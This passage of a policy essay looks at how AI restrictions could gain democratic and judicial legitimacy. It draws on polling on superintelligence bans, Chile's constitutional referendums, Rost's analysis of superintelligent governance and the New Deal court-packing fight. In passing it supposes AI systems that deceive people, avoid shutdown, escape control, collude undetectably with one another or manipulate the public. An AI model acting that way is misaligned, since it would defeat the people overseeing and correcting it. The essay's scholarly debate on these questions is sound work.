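| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What American AI companies should do | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%; slow down 47% |

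Support for a ban ranged from 63 to 21 percent among the same people on the same two days, depending on the alternative offered. Only 21 percent chose a ban over standards, yet 82 percent agreed with something close to a ban, that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI before proving they can control it. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. The AI Policy Institute interprets the vote for a ban as mainly a rejection of having no rules. Its questions on local data centres are consistent with that, since support for banning the centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative changed from no AI rules to guardrails.

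The choice between standards and a ban is not neutral either, because the survey described standards that would prevent AI from evading human control. Advocates of a ban doubt that any standards could do this, but many respondents who picked standards may have assumed they would work. The 68 percent figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) is therefore weak evidence that voters prefer a ban on superintelligence to every other policy.

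In the 2025 survey, 64 percent supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37 percent must have supported both. Most people want a more cautious approach but have not settled on a particular one. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the survey, calls the preference for strong, independent oversight "a clear mandate". The results justify that claim for oversight in general, but not for any specific law.

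None of these figures measures salience. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that midterm voters were most concerned with economics. An Associated Press poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that about 8 in 10 adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few think either party would handle AI better. People can sincerely hold a view about superintelligence without voting on it. Support that doesn't affect votes is easy for politicians to ignore and for a well-funded opposition to reverse, as supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment learned.

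### Whether the opinions survive argument

The 2025 survey gives some indication of the public's considered judgement. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 72 percent would not develop superhuman AI under current conditions, against 49 percent of the lowest-scoring group. But the scored items included whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. People who believe it can do these things score higher and have more reason to worry, so the score partly measures concern. People who work in AI or machine learning were far less worried, and 52 percent of them supported unrestricted development.

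A deliberative poll directly tests how information changes people's opinions. A representative sample answers a questionnaire, studies balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method. In October 2023 his colleagues at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on generative AI for Meta, the owner of Facebook, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants generally became more positive about AI's effects. Afterwards, majorities in each country accepted chatbots that imitate people or remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about it.

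This is the opposite of what one would expect from the 2025 knowledge scores, although the subjects differ. Learning more may make people more comfortable with chatbots but less comfortable with superintelligence. Meta also commissioned the exercise and had an interest in the result. A fair test for superintelligence would need a sponsor with no stake in the result and briefing material approved by both developers and their critics. It should offer participants the real alternatives, including licensing, a temporary ban and a permanent ban, and question them again a year later, since the effect of a weekend's discussion may fade.

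### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two separate conditions are met: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on October 22, 2025, and listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Statement doesn't specify which public must agree, how much support is enough or how to measure it.

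Signatures on the Statement can't establish a democratic mandate, because the signers chose themselves and nobody counted the people who declined. The Statement's website has listed 71,390 signatures, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives more than 133,000. According to Future of Life Institute material, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, instead used the 2025 survey to say that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible. It includes people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, so it doesn't show how many oppose building it.

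The same survey gives a rough idea of how hard the condition would be to meet. The 16 percent who already accept development would count as buy-in. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable, and everyone waiting for that confirmation believed them, another 34 percent would join, bringing buy-in to 50 percent. Adding all the ambiguous respondents would raise it to 66 percent. Another 30 percent think nobody should ever develop superintelligence. Buy-in might amount to a bare majority even after a scientific consensus, and one in five respondents trusts nobody for guidance on AI safety.

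Scientific agreement should come before the vote, because a vote held earlier would measure people's guesses about safety. A workable test would start with a published scientific finding about a particular kind of system, put it before a citizens' assembly, and then hold a national vote on a question that named the system and the conditions for building it. The test could also require a second favourable vote two years later, to show that support had lasted. A 60 percent threshold would be defensible for a decision that may be irreversible, but it would be hard to meet on the 2025 numbers.

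Critics can fairly object that the Statement requires buy-in to lift the ban but not to impose it. Its supporters could answer that a ban preserves the present situation and that Congress can repeal it, whereas a superintelligent system might be impossible to recall. That justifies a lower threshold for imposing the ban, but some threshold is still needed. Respondents in 2025 also saw real losses in never building such systems, since 67 percent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to go ahead. An ordinary statute, which the Constitution probably allows, would give a temporary ban enough democratic authority. A permanent ban written into the Constitution would need the same kind of evidence of buy-in as lifting it.

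### Chile's three votes

Chile held a vote before drafting a new constitution and another on each finished text, which makes it a good test of whether wide participation produces consent. After mass protests in 2019, the main parties agreed to ask voters whether to replace the constitution dating from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. In October 2020, before anyone knew what the new text would say, 78 percent voted to replace the old one, and a similar majority chose to have an elected convention write the new one. Voting was voluntary and only about half the electorate took part, so the 5.9 million votes in favour came from about 40 percent of eligible voters.

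The convention was unusually open. It had equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for Indigenous peoples among its 155 members, and nearly a million people signed proposals for articles. But only 43 percent of voters had taken part in electing it, and the right won too few seats to block anything, so the majority had little reason to compromise. In September 2022, with voting now compulsory, 62 percent rejected the draft. The 7.9 million people who voted against it outnumbered those who had voted to begin the process by 2 million. The defeat shows that the people who take part in drafting can be very different from the people who vote. It doesn't prove that participation was useless, because many Chileans disliked specific provisions and false claims about the text circulated widely.

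Chile then tried a more controlled process, in which experts chosen by Congress prepared a first text for an elected council to revise. The hard-right Republican Party won the most seats on the council. Seven months later, in December 2023, 56 percent of voters rejected the council's draft too. Voting was compulsory both times, and the same electorate that chose the council rejected its text. An election victory for politicians who promise new AI rules would therefore not establish consent to the rules themselves.

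A final vote on the actual text is therefore worth holding despite its drawbacks, provided that workable rules remain in place if voters reject it. Chile's old constitution stayed in force after voters rejected both proposed replacements. If Americans rejected a proposed AI amendment, the country would still be governed by existing statutes, so Congress should pass AI statutes before the vote.

### People who bear the risk and have no vote

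The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. A superintelligent system that escaped control would also endanger the other 96 percent, and no American referendum could consent for them. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standard that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. Few laws could meet that standard, because almost every large country's decisions affect people abroad, but a risk of catastrophe is more serious than the usual spillovers of trade or monetary policy.

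Nuclear testing is a close precedent for a government endangering people abroad who cannot vote for it. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric tests. France did not accept the court's jurisdiction, but in 1974 it announced that it would end the tests. People abroad had some influence only because their governments could bring a case and apply diplomatic pressure.

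A vote to restrict AI is easier to justify to foreigners than a vote to permit it, because letting American companies build superintelligence imposes a risk on people in other countries, and stopping them reduces it. The distinction isn't perfect, since a foreign patient might die waiting for a cure that superintelligence would have found, and an American ban could leave the field to a less careful country. Even so, it supports requiring more than a national majority before the United States lifts a ban.

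A treaty is the obvious way to get that consent, though many governments that would sign it don't represent their own people well. An international citizens' assembly could supplement it. In the Meta forum, researchers ran the same deliberation in four countries at once. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery discussed climate change, though no government had to act on its conclusions. Americans seem open to sharing the decision. Respondents to the 2025 survey ranked international scientific organisations first among the bodies they wanted to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute found 55 percent in favour of coordinating standards with allies and 26 percent against.

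### Consent when nobody can follow the system

Voters routinely authorise institutions they don't understand in detail, such as central banks. They can still judge the results, and legislators with expert staff can question and replace the officials. Tony Rost argues in an April 2026 paper that these checks rest on an unstated assumption that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability.

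Rost imagines a superintelligent system with real governing power within strict limits. It handles one assigned area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions keep authority over everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, then tests the arrangement against six requirements.

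| Requirement | What goes wrong | How Rost classifies the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't assess reasons that exceed human understanding | Structural, needs new political theory |
| Non-domination (nobody holds unchecked power over others) | The system could interfere at will, even if it never does | Structural, needs new political theory |
| Limited scope | Good performance keeps creating reasons to give it more work | Structural, better design might help |
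| Resilience | Everything depends on a single system | Structural, better design might help |
| Accountability | Overseers can't evaluate its explanations or be sure that sanctions work | Depends on technical progress |
| Ability to correct it | Nobody has shown how to keep such a system correctable | Depends on technical progress |

He thinks the four structural failures persist however engineers build the system. His most original claim is that the checks stop being independent. A secretive central bank can still answer to a legislature, so a weakness in one check doesn't spread to the others. With a superintelligent system, public justification, accountability and protection from domination all depend on whether humans can evaluate what it does, so they weaken together.

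The count of four structural failures is uncertain. Rost says that if humans could understand the system's reasoning but it is hidden from them, better tools for inspecting AI could solve the legitimacy problem, which would leave three. He also says that the combined weakening of accountability has a structural character, so it could count as a fifth. He does not study an architecture in which several systems check one another, though he thinks it might ease the problems of resilience and domination. However, such systems might collude, and humans would struggle to detect it.

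A larger weakness is the inference that a system with superior ability must have reasons nobody can follow. Rost argues that a system forced to reason in human terms would lose its advantage, but finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks. A mathematician can check each line of a proof without knowing how someone thought of it. Similarly, a superintelligent system might find a policy that no human would have found, and then give reasons that any citizen could assess. This works best where people can test the answer independently, and badly for choices between competing values or predictions about events decades away. A system that could explain anything clearly could also mislead people convincingly.

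Rost considers the objection that superintelligence was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, since central banks largely pass on accountability and emergency powers strain the requirement of correction. These results show that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a system defined as far beyond human understanding could ever pass, so the reply only partly succeeds. His argument is better read as an account of what democratic consent requires than as a test of superintelligence.

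His paper is also about AI that governs, whereas most proposed rules concern humans who govern AI. Voters can decide that a person must be able to switch off a model, or that only an elected official may order the use of force, without understanding the model's reasoning. But they need some independent way to judge a system before they can meaningfully give it authority, and periodic renewal of that authority means little if the system supplies the evidence for it. A referendum could therefore be good evidence that voters consent to a limit on AI but poor evidence that they consent to rule by AI, even with the same turnout and majority.

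### Letting the public write an AI's constitution

One response is to involve the public in deciding what AI systems should value. The law professor Gilad Abiri thinks that a private company can't give democratic authority to a document like Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens draft a constitution for AI through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, that the law require developers to use it in training every frontier model in the country, and that special courts interpret it. Abiri concedes that individual AI decisions would often remain hard to explain, but people could at least read and dispute the principles behind them.

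In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for how a chatbot should behave. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on them showed less social bias on a standard test than a comparison model and performed about as well on language and mathematics. The exercise showed that public input can change a trained model, but participants did not debate the statements, and Anthropic organised the process and turned the statements into principles.

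Beltoft and colleagues, working on plans for a Danish national model, propose a way to handle public disagreement. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and print the minority's wording beside the majority's. This record would help show whether the same group loses every time. In a simulation, the process stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people with good intentions held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. A real process would first have to find those people. Whoever designs the procedure also makes political choices before any public has authorised them, and Beltoft and colleagues admit that they can't remove this problem.

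In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) accepts that a well-behaved system can still lack legitimacy in the sociological sense, because people also ask who had the right to set its rules. He recommends setting those rules in institutions that people already recognise, explaining them in familiar terms, and giving anyone affected a real chance to appeal. These steps would make AI decisions easier to accept, though a persuasive system might also win acceptance by manipulation.

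A public AI constitution would also leave the largest questions open. It could govern how a model answers a citizen or when it refuses an official, but not whether a company may build superintelligence, who may own it, or whether a president may use it to replace the civil service. Rules on those questions have to bind people, and courts have to enforce them. Chile's million signatures are a reason to put even the model's constitution to a final vote, because people who choose to help draft principles for a chatbot are unlikely to be typical of those who will live with it.

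## Winning acceptance in the courts

A rule that most voters want can still fail in court, because a company that dislikes it can ask a judge to block it. The Supreme Court blocked much of the early New Deal, then within a few years accepted federal power over almost the whole economy. Historians still disagree about why the justices changed course, and the answer affects how much a court's approval of an AI rule would prove.

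### From defeat to acceptance

In 1934 Justices Willis Van Devanter, George Sutherland, Pierce Butler and James McReynolds usually voted to strike down economic regulation, while Louis Brandeis, Harlan Fiske Stone and Benjamin Cardozo usually voted to uphold it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts cast the deciding votes in most of the close cases.

That March, in *Nebbia v. New York*, Hughes and Roberts helped uphold the conviction of a grocer who had sold milk below the state's minimum price. Earlier rulings had let states control prices mainly in businesses "affected with a public interest", such as railways and grain warehouses. Roberts's opinion dropped that limit, so a state with a reasonable purpose could now regulate prices in any trade. McReynolds wrote to a former solicitor general that *Nebbia*, together with a ruling that let Minnesota postpone foreclosures,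 marked "the end of the constitution as you and I regarded it".

Federal laws did much worse over the next two years. In May 1935 Roberts wrote the 5–4 opinion striking down pensions for railway workers. Three weeks later the Court unanimously rejected the National Industrial Recovery Act in a case about Brooklyn poultry slaughterers. In 1936 it struck down the farm programme and then, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, wage and hour rules for coal mines, because it considered mining a local business. Finally, in *Tipaldo*, Roberts joined the four conservatives to strike down New York's minimum wage for women. They relied on *Adkins*, a 1923 ruling against a similar law in Washington, D.C.

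Six months later the justices considered almost the same question in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, in which a chambermaid claimed unpaid wages under Washington State's minimum wage law. Stone was ill when they voted in private, and the other eight split four to four, with Roberts now in favour of the law. The justices waited for Stone, who was expected to support it. He returned a few days before Roosevelt announced a bill to enlarge the Court. According to *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?* (Ho and Quinn, 2010), the justices then delayed their decision so that they would not appear to have given in to Roosevelt.

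Roosevelt's bill would have created a new seat for every justice who did not retire within six months of turning 70, giving him six appointments at once. A hostile newspaper owner named the plan "court packing". Roosevelt first claimed that elderly judges could not keep up with their work, an excuse that The Nation's *When FDR Took On the Supreme Court* calls "transparently pretextual". Hughes replied with a letter to the Senate showing that the Court was up to date with its work.

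| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1, 1936 | The Court strikes down New York's minimum wage in *Tipaldo* |
| November 3, 1936 | Roosevelt wins re-election |
| December 19, 1936 | Roberts votes in private to uphold Washington's minimum wage |
| February 5, 1937 | Roosevelt announces the court-packing plan |
| February 8–11 | The justices hear argument on the National Labor Relations Act |
| March 29 | The Court announces *Parrish*, overruling *Adkins* |
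| April 12 | The Court upholds the National Labor Relations Act, 5–4 |
| May 18 | Van Devanter announces his retirement, and a Senate committee votes against the plan |
| May 24 | The Court upholds the Social Security Act |
| July 22 | The Senate abandons the plan |

The labour ruling, *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel*, let Congress protect unions in manufacturing, which was hard to reconcile with the Court's ruling on mining eleven months earlier. Meanwhile, Roosevelt refused a compromise that would have given him two new justices. He became ready to bargain only shortly before his main ally, Senate majority leader Joseph Robinson, died on July 14. The Senate then sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20, after a fight that lasted 168 days, according to a review published by the Independent Institute.

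Roosevelt got his majority anyway, through ordinary vacancies. No seat had opened in his first term, but he made eight appointments in the six years from the summer of 1937. By February 1941, when the Court decided *United States v. Darby*, five of the eight sitting justices were his. The Court unanimously upheld a federal minimum wage and overruled the 1918 decision against the child labour law. In 1942, while the Court was considering *Wickard v. Filburn*, Justice Robert Jackson, another Roosevelt appointee, wrote privately that judges had "no legal judgment upon economic effects" to set against the policy judgement of Congress.

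### Pressure or legal development

Externalist historians, of whom William Leuchtenburg is the most prominent, attribute the change mainly to political pressure. Internalists, led by Barry Cushman, attribute it mainly to legal arguments and precedents. Cushman (2014) gives an overview of the debate in *The Jurisprudence of the Hughes Court* and places the two camps on a spectrum, since both accept that law and politics mattered.

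Cushman treats *Nebbia* as the real turning point for laws on prices and wages. Once Roberts had allowed a state to fix the price of milk, there was little basis left for the old objection to fixing wages, and *Parrish* only confirmed this. Cushman also sees less of a break in the Social Security cases than most accounts do. Two of the four conservatives, Van Devanter and Sutherland, voted to uphold the old-age pensions, and Roberts had endorsed a broad reading of the federal spending power even while striking down the farm programme.

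He also argues that the threat to the Court had faded by the time the justices announced their decisions. By late February, senators had told the justices that opponents had enough votes to block the bill with a filibuster. He also asks why, if elections moved the justices, they struck down so many New Deal laws after the Democrats' triumph in the 1934 midterms.

The justices sometimes voted against their own policy preferences. Stone and Brandeis disliked the farm programme but voted to uphold it. In a 1922 case about a violent coal strike, the Court unanimously ruled for the union because it thought federal antitrust law did not reach mining, and McReynolds wrote on the draft, "I am sorry you can't make the scoundrels pay." These examples show that precedent could constrain the justices, but they are not evidence about what Roberts was thinking in the winter of 1936.

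In *Law, Politics, and the New Deal(s)*, Laura Kalman, an externalist historian who had earlier dismissed Cushman's account, calls it plausible and accepts that parts of the shift may have begun before 1937. She still thinks politics explains more. Senator Burton Wheeler, who led the opposition to court-packing, himself proposed an amendment that would let Congress override the Court by re-enacting a law with two-thirds majorities after an election. Defeating Roosevelt's bill would therefore not have made the justices safe. Even Richard Friedman, who is on Cushman's side of the debate, thinks some version of court-packing would probably have passed the Senate if Robinson had lived.

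Leuchtenburg offers a possible answer to the puzzle about 1934. Van Devanter's papers indicate that he and others like him seriously thought the Republicans might win in 1936. Until the Republicans lost that election, conservative justices could regard the New Deal as a passing emergency that the next president would end.

Ackerman calls the debate over what moved Hughes and Roberts tired and says the answer doesn't matter. What matters to him is that everybody could see the Court giving way, which made both court-packing and a formal amendment seem unnecessary. He agrees with Cushman that the new doctrine was complete only with *Darby* and *Wickard*, but he argues that the justices reacted to the election and then to Roosevelt's threat. He also rejects Roberts's explanation for switching on the minimum wage, which was that New York's lawyers had never asked the Court to overrule *Adkins*.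 Kalman reasonably concludes that Ackerman has joined the externalists in spite of himself.

Ackerman also credits the old Court for resisting. He argues that by striking down the first New Deal programme, the justices forced reformers to produce a clearer one and defend it to voters. The National Industrial Recovery Act was a failure, and its replacements were better laws, but Kalman thinks Ackerman gives the Court too much credit for them.

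### What the votes show

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Kevin Quinn, then a law professor at Berkeley, asked the narrower question of whether and when Roberts's voting changed abruptly. They collected the 2,813 votes in the 334 cases on which the justices disagreed between February 1932 and June 1941.

Their model resembles the ones that testing companies use to score exams. It places the justices on a single line, with those who often vote together close to each other. The probability that a justice joins the majority in a case is Φ(βθ − α), where θ is the justice's position, α reflects how much dissent the case attracted, and β reflects how closely the split followed the justices' order on the line, and in which direction. Φ, the normal distribution function, converts βθ − α to a number between 0 and 1.

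Ho and Quinn did not have to label any ruling liberal or conservative, because the voting alliances determine β. A case with strange alliances gets a β near zero and barely affects anyone's position. In one such case, a murder appeal, Brandeis dissented alongside two of the conservatives.

To test for a switch, they treated Roberts as two people, one voting before the Court announced *Parrish* and one voting afterwards. The earlier Roberts falls between Hughes and the conservatives. The later one is statistically indistinguishable from Brandeis, and the estimated probability that he had not moved left is practically zero. The raw figures show the same jump. (A Supreme Court term is named after the year in which it starts, so *Parrish* belongs to the 1936 term.)

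| Term | Divided cases | Roberts agreed with all three liberals | Roberts agreed with all four conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (from February 1932) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
| 1936 | 33 | 73% | 18% |

Ho and Quinn then tried 61 different cases as the possible turning point. When they left out the 1936 term, they found no leftward movement by Roberts, which counts against the idea that he had been drifting towards the liberals since *Nebbia*. With that term included, the break most likely came near its beginning, soon after Roosevelt's re-election. The evidence for a simultaneous shift by Hughes is weaker.

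Roberts then moved back to the right, and within three terms he was the most conservative justice on the Court. Ho and Quinn are more cautious about this finding, because Roosevelt replaced so many justices so quickly that few remained to compare Roberts with.

They don't claim to know why Roberts moved. Votes on who won also don't record the justices' reasoning, and a run of unusual cases might produce a similar pattern. But an internalist now has to explain what made one term's cases so different. The evidence on when he moved is weaker than the evidence that he moved, because the Court decided only about a dozen divided cases that term before it announced *Parrish*.

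The table also lends some support to a third view. In *The Hughes Court*, Tushnet argues that there was no constitutional revolution in 1937, because the Court had been largely progressive since Hughes became chief justice in 1930. Roberts sided with the liberals as often in early 1932 as in the 1936 term, though twelve cases is a very small sample. On this view, the question is why he sided with the conservatives from 1934 to 1936.

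### What the order of events rules out

Roberts cast his vote in *Parrish* almost seven weeks before Roosevelt announced his plan to pack the Court, and Roosevelt had kept the plan secret even from his allies in Congress. The popular story that Roberts gave in to the threat therefore can't be true of that case.

The dates don't rule out other kinds of pressure. Roberts voted six weeks after the landslide, and six months after a decision on New York's minimum wage that even conservative newspapers had attacked. He knew that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to curb the Court. In 1954 he testified before Congress about the "tremendous strain and threat to the existing Court" that the plan had caused.

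The plan could also have influenced every decision after *Parrish*. The U.S. Senate's *Arguments in the Cases Arising Under the Railway Labor Act* (1937) records that the justices heard the labour cases from February 8 to 11, starting three days after Roosevelt announced the plan. Cushman may be right that the bill was doomed by then, but the justices could not know that Roosevelt would refuse every compromise. A reviewer at Law & Liberty argues that the months of uncertainty encouraged the Court to change course.

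The Nation reports that Kalman went further in a 2022 book, arguing that the threat was indispensable because Roosevelt could not count on Roberts to stay with the liberals. The finding that Roberts soon moved back to the right makes that fear look sensible, but nobody can show that he would have voted differently in April and May without the threat. The record supports only that the election or the reaction to *Tipaldo* may have moved him in December, that the plan may have kept him there until summer, and that Roosevelt's appointments made his vote unimportant after that.

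### Four ways a court can accept a change

Courts may accept a contested change because lawyers persuade the judges, because resisting looks dangerous, because the judges defer to elections, or because new judges replace them. All four probably played some part between 1934 and 1942, but some add more to a rule's legitimacy than others.

Persuading judges gives a rule the firmest legal legitimacy, because their published reasons are their real ones and anyone can test them. In 1935 the Court unanimously struck down a law that let bankrupt farmers keep mortgaged land for five years. Congress passed a milder version that protected lenders better, and the Court unanimously upheld it the same day it announced *Parrish*. The changes to the law are enough to explain that decision, without supposing that the justices acted out of fear. But a good legal argument is no evidence that voters want a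 rule, and a later Court may find the opposite argument better, as it did in 2026 when it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Prudence under pressure means upholding a law that the judges believe to be invalid, in order to protect the Court. The ruling is still binding, and avoiding a constitutional crisis has some moral value, which is why Ackerman praises Hughes as a statesman. But pressure works just as well for a leader whom voters never authorised. A president who controlled superintelligent systems could frighten judges more than Roosevelt did, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that he deserved it.

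Judges who defer to an election gain only as much democratic authority as the voters gave. In 1936, voters gave considerable support to federal regulation and old-age insurance but rather little to limiting the Court. Deference also fits poorly with a judge's duty to protect people from majorities. It is therefore a better reason to uphold a law licensing AI companies than to uphold one that lets the government use AI to watch its critics.

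New appointments are the most clearly lawful method, because the Constitution gives the choice to an elected president and Senate. They also take time, so a movement usually has to keep winning elections. Roosevelt won in 1936 and 1940, and the Court completed the change in 1942. Much also depends on how many seats happen to fall vacant. Opponents can use the same method to undo the change, and they need only win the presidency and a Senate majority to do so.

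### Writing an AI statute that courts can uphold

Legislators can do more about persuasion than about the other methods. American Heritage describes many of the first New Deal emergency bills as "poorly drafted", and Cushman attributes much of the later success to lawyers who drafted better laws, chose better test cases and argued them better. Existing doctrine allows most of the AI rules under discussion, so the aim for those rules is to avoid losing winnable cases.

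**Drafting.** Congress should set the standard itself. In January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on shipping illegally produced oil because the law did not tell the president when to apply it. Congress passed a replacement with clear standards within seven weeks. Fixing such a defect afterwards can be harder. In a note reproduced in the SEC Historical Society's *Memorandum Re No. 401* (1936), Justice Stone wrote that in the justices' private discussion of the farm programme, Hughes wanted to strike it down because the agriculture secretary had set the tax rate. Hughes did not think Congress had cured the problem by adopting the rate later. The Court decided the case on another ground, and judges accept delegation more readily today. Still, it would take little effort to put the harms that an AI agency must prevent, and the test for deciding which models it covers, in the original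 Act.

Each part of the law should also be able to work without the others. The 1935 coal law had separate rules on labour and prices, and stated that either could survive alone. The Court struck down both anyway, because it thought Congress had meant them to operate together. An AI law that makes a licence depend on one combined safety assessment runs the same risk. If a court found that the part of the assessment dealing with a model's answers violated free speech, it might strike down the security rules for the model's weights too.

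A second source of power would help if the courts rejected the first. The Social Security Act relied on Congress's power to tax and spend, which avoided the argument about commerce. Congress could likewise tax very large training runs and exempt licensed ones, though the Supreme Court's pending case on home distilling may show how far the taxing power goes.

The National Labor Relations Act opens with findings that employers' refusal to bargain leads to strikes that interrupt trade between states. This was easy to believe when the Supreme Court heard challenges to the Act, because strikers had occupied General Motors plants in Michigan for six weeks, and the strike ended on the last day of argument. Congress should similarly record specific incidents, test results and ways one company's model could cause harm in other states, which would help much more than general statements that AI will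 transform society. Findings don't guarantee success. In 2000 the Court struck down part of the Violence Against Women Act despite a large record of national economic effects, because it considered the link to commerce too indirect.

The government defended the labour law in simultaneous cases against a bus company, a news agency, a steelmaker, a trailer manufacturer and a clothing firm. The steelmaker owned mines, ships and railways in several states, so it would have seemed absurd to rule that its labour relations were purely local. The Court then applied the same principle to the clothing firm. The first AI case should likewise involve a large developer, preferably one that had ignored a serious warning. An academic who had published some code would be a bad choice. But companies can sue before the government enforces anything, so they may choose the first case themselves. Congress can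 reduce that advantage by sending all challenges to one appeals court, as it already does for many federal regulations.

**Timing.** Congress passed both the labour law and the Social Security Act in the summer of 1935, and the Court ruled on them in the spring of 1937. By then an election had taken place and workers were already paying Social Security taxes. An AI law that passed early in a Congress would probably reach the justices on a similar schedule, after voters had a chance to punish the legislators who passed it. The delay helps only if the law is in force in the meantime. Judges can suspend a new statute while they consider it, but they are less likely to do so if it starts with light duties, such as notifying the regulator of large training runs, and adds heavier ones later.

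The New Dealers had time to replace a law the courts struck down with a better one, but Congress should not count on having that time. An AI law struck down after two years of litigation would have to be rewritten for much more capable systems.

### What threatening the Court would cost

Roosevelt failed to add justices to the Supreme Court, even though he had just won a landslide and his party held more than three quarters of the Senate. Supporters of an AI law that lost in court might also threaten to add justices, but few presidents have been in a better position to do so than he was.

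Roosevelt's attempt to pack the Court divided the Democrats. Kalman argues that it helped end reform through Congress and the presidency for a quarter of a century, leaving the courts as the main route to social change. The Nation puts less blame on the attempt, since a recession and a wave of strikes would probably have hurt Democrats in the 1938 elections anyway. Roosevelt's success in shifting the Court also weakened his case for packing it. Vladeck argues in *The Switch in Time That Saved Nine* that Congress found it easier to resist him once the Court seemed to be moderating.

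Kalman's later argument is the best one for making such threats, because Roosevelt arguably saved two great statutes by losing the court-packing fight. He had few alternatives. Robinson told the Senate in February 1937 that members had proposed at least 22 constitutional amendments, and that none could win even a simple majority in both houses. A movement facing a hostile Court and an urgent danger from AI might have equally few alternatives.

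A court-packing fight over AI would do more harm, however. Supporters would spend months fighting about judges while the systems they wanted to control kept improving. At the pace METR measured in 2026, time horizons would double about one and a half times in 168 days. The damage to the courts would be worse. Anyone who fears that a president could use AI to act without other people's cooperation needs judges who are willing to rule against him. If Congress added six justices to save a licensing law, it would show the next president how to get around them. Wheeler's amendment would at least have changed the Court's role openly, by a procedure that requires ratification by 38 states, but it would have been much harder to reverse than a few extra seats.

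### Acceptance without consent

An AI rule needs the courts' acceptance to have any practical effect. If the Supreme Court held a licensing law unconstitutional, lower courts would refuse to enforce it, officials would mostly stop trying, and developers would carry on without licences. In Ackerman's account, too, a constitutional moment isn't complete until the Court builds the change into its later decisions.

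But courts can uphold a law without finding that the people chose it. Judges now require little more of an economic law than that Congress had a rational basis for it, and an unpopular law that lobbyists wrote can pass that test as easily as one that voters demanded. A ruling upholding an AI law would therefore be poor evidence of a popular mandate, however many justices joined it.

Acceptance by the courts would not show that the law deserved obedience, either. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), a Court composed almost entirely of Roosevelt's appointees deferred to the elected government and upheld an order that forced Japanese Americans from their homes. Roberts was one of three dissenters.

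Courts can also reject a rule that the public supports. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down New York's minimum wage, which The Nation counts among the most popular reforms. Even Landon, Roosevelt's Republican opponent that year, proposed a constitutional amendment to let states regulate wages and working conditions.

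## Making AI rules last while keeping them open to correction

Even if the courts uphold an AI law, a later Congress can repeal it. Supporters of an AI rule therefore need to know what would keep it in force after their party loses power. They also need a way to correct it, because they will write it before anyone understands superintelligence well.

### What kept the New Deal in place

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. Article V of the US Constitution does this formally, but the New Dealers did it without an amendment. Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937 and came to see their pensions as earned. When an adviser criticised the tax in 1941, Roosevelt replied that because of it "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

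In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the law professor Daryl Levinson uses the term positive feedback for cases where a law creates a group with a stake in keeping it. The law often also gives that group the money or organisation to defend it. Homeowners, for example, defend the tax deduction for mortgage interest.

Agencies also helped New Deal policies last. Levinson cites research on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which Democrats in Congress passed when they expected to lose the presidency. The Act's procedures made it hard for agencies to abandon New Deal policies. The public-comment process that would slow an AI regulator today comes from that Act.

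Judges were a third, since Roosevelt's appointees stayed on the bench long after he died. Still, as Law & Liberty points out, opponents went on believing that many New Deal policies were unconstitutional.

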